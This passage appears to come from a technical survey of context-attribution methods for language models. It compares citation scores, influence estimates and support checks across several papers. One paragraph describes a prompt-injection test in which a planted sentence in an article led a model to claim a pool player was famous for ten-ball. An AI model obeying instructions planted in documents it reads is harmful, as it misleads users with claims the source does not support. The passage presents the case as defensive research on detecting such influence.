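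| | Qwen3-8B, general model | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Citation F1, radiology reports | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| Citation F1, conversations | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| The same, when the model is asked for citations | 34.1 | 41.9 |
| The same, for random citations | 31.0 | 30.3 |
| AUROC for detecting sentences not fully supported | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Supported sentences, nothing withheld | 62.2% | 61.7% |
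| Supported sentences, lowest-scoring 20% withheld | about 64–65% | 72.6% |

About 38 of every 100 sentences from the medical model were not fully supported. Withholding 20 sentences removed about 16 of these and 4 fully supported ones, so 22 of the 80 sentences the clinician would see without a warning were still not fully supported. A simple measure of similarity in meaning detected such sentences just as well for this model (0.76) and better for the general one (0.70).

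The citation scores are very high, but Claude Opus 4.6 produced the reference answers by judging which source sentences supported each summary sentence, so the scores again measure support rather than dependence. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that attention is only correlated with a sentence's origin. Even when the medical model's citations exactly matched the reference, 37% of its sentences were not fully supported, so a system can evidently find the right part of the source and still distort it.

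Averaging the attention of all the heads can also predict the effects of deletion quite poorly, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found for Phi-3.5-mini in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but AT2 can then trace a new response in less time than a single run. It is about as accurate as methods that need many deletions for each response. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) selects heads by replacing the evidence in a document with unrelated material and keeping the heads whose attention to that spot falls most. It located evidence about seven times faster than prompting the same model for citations.

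### Tracing a reply through earlier turns

In a conversation, a source can influence a reply indirectly, through something the system said earlier. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a simple example in the ContextCite paper: "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the birth date from the source may not change the stated age, because the age follows from the first sentence, which stays in place during the test.

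*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service in which an assistant tells a user that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim depends on the user's health reason for cancelling and on a database record of the insurance, which the assistant had combined in an earlier turn. A single attribution pass over the conversation instead gives the highest score to the latest database result, which only confirms the cancellation.

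Tokengeist selects up to three high-scoring earlier turns, then traces any assistant turns among them in the same way until it reaches something the user or the system's instructions supplied. It traces a database result back to the request that produced it. On one set of customer-service conversations, tracing with Llama-3.1-8B's average attention found 18.6% of the original sources in a single pass and 89.1% when repeated. The F1 for links between turns rose from 20.3 to 52.5.

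The second improvement is more informative, because any method that visits more turns will tend to find more sources. The share of sources found by text similarity, which uses nothing from inside the model, rose from 39.8% to 76.5%, but its F1 for links reached only 14.7. GPT-4.1 wrote these conversations, so Llama's attention shows where the information appears in them, not what influenced GPT-4.1. On a smaller set of conversations that Llama generated, the share of sources found still rose from 31.3% to 89.3%. Language models produced the reference links, and people checked a sample. Most of the long chains involve database requests, so ordinary conversations about a document may behave differently.

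### Detecting answers from memory

The most useful comparison of these methods concerns answers that a model gives from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested how well each method separated such answers from answers taken from the passages, across six models:

| What the method compares | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Predictions with and without the passages, at the disputed word | 0.79 |
| The same, over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
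| The effect of whole passages, for example by removing one at a time | 0.59–0.67 |

Whether the measure was applied to single words or whole sentences mattered more than the choice of formula. In "The first iPhone came out in 2007", a model could predict most of the words with or without a source, so averaging over the sentence dilutes the evidence from the date. This favours the first step of MIRAGE, which also works word by word. But that step compares all the passages with none, so it shows only that the passages mattered, and a second step is needed to find out which one.

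*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports worse results. ContextCite was best at predicting the effects of random deletions, and AttriBoT, which approximates deleting one passage at a time, was best at picking the single most important passage. But every method scored close to chance (an AUROC of about 0.5) at identifying whether the model had used a passage or its own knowledge. The two papers set different tasks, so their figures don't conflict, but a method that predicts the effects of deletions well may not detect when the model is using its own knowledge.

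### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose passage B in the New York example also gives the date of the merger. The log-odds of "1898" are now 3 with either passage or both, and −2 with neither. Deleting only one passage leaves the log-odds at 3 because the other still gives the date, so a test that removes one passage at a time would score both as irrelevant. The method in *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), which ranks sentences by the shift that removing each one causes, has the same weakness.

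Random deletion does better because it sometimes removes both passages. The log-odds average 3 when A is present and (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 when it is absent, so A's weight is 2.5, as is B's. Together the weights account for the full effect of 5, but each passage looks half as important as a single passage would. The linear model also wrongly predicts that deleting A alone would lower the log-odds by 2.5.

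Shapley values average a passage's contribution over every possible order of adding the passages, and they give the same equal split. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats equal credit as a requirement. Equal credit makes sense for sharing revenue among publishers, but it doesn't identify the passage that the model used. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that calculating the values exactly is practical only for a few documents.

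Long documents often repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that about a fifth of the questions in their main test sample relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the evidence. A report might give a figure in a chart, for example, and repeat it in the text. For each of four models, they then took questions that the model had answered correctly and whose facts had copies, and hid parts of the documents. In 41% to 56% of cases, the answer stayed correct when they hid the marked location but became wrong when they hid every known copy. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, but the effect was large in all four. ContextCite split the credit as in the New York example, giving the marked passage about a third of the score it gave a passage with no copy.

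Hiding all the copies shows whether the response depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read. Yuan and colleagues also had a model find the copies. Hiding the ones it found had 78% of the effect of hiding all the ones they had marked.

Deleting a passage from the prompt doesn't remove any copy of its information in the model's memory. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts a piece of information as influential only if removing it changes the answer, so information that reinforces an answer the model would give anyway doesn't count. If a model has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, deleting the passage that says so may not change its answer, even if the model used the passage. Replacing the fact, as Abbas and colleagues did, is a better test in such cases.

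### Combining influence and support

A passage can influence a response without supporting it, which is easiest to see when someone plants an instruction in a document. In one ContextCite test, an article described a Japanese pool player who had won a world championship in nine-ball. A planted sentence told the model to talk about ten-ball, and the model replied that the player was famous for ten-ball, which nothing in the article supported. Across such attacks, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only about 20 cases each.

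Cohen-Wang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of check. They used ContextCite to find the sentences that most influenced an answer, then asked the same model whether those sentences justified it. On 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, this identified wrong answers considerably better than giving the model the whole source. The test measured whether answers were correct, not whether the source supported them, but it suggests that a support check works better when limited to the influential passages.

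The next table shows the results that valid checks of the cited passage should give, based on what the checks measure. These are not detection rates from an experiment.

| What went wrong | Support check | Influence check |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented a detail and cited an unrelated passage | fails | little influence |
| The model misread the passage or obeyed an instruction in it | fails | strong influence |
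| The model answered from memory and cited a passage that agrees | passes | little influence |
| The model used one passage but cited another that lacks the fact | fails | little influence, but strong for the other passage |
| The model answered a question about red fruit with a fact about limes | passes | strong influence |
| The passage itself is false | passes | strong influence |

In three of these cases, a support check is enough to reject the response or its citation, and the influence check then helps a developer find the cause. Only the influence check can detect the third case, but it gives the same result when a second passage contains the same fact. Removing all the copies at once, or changing the fact in all of them, helps to distinguish these two situations. Neither check detects the last two errors, which require a judge that reads the user's question and a separate fact-check.

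The computation and model access required limit how often a developer can check influence. ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs per response, though these can run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the response. It also needs the probability of a given response, which may not be available for a hosted model. MIRAGE and the attention methods need the model's weights or internal calculations. A developer without any of this access can still delete or edit passages and generate new answers, but this takes several runs for each passage. A sensible approach is therefore to check support for every response, and to check influence only for failures whose cause is unclear and for supported answers that would become dangerous if the model kept repeating them after the document changed.
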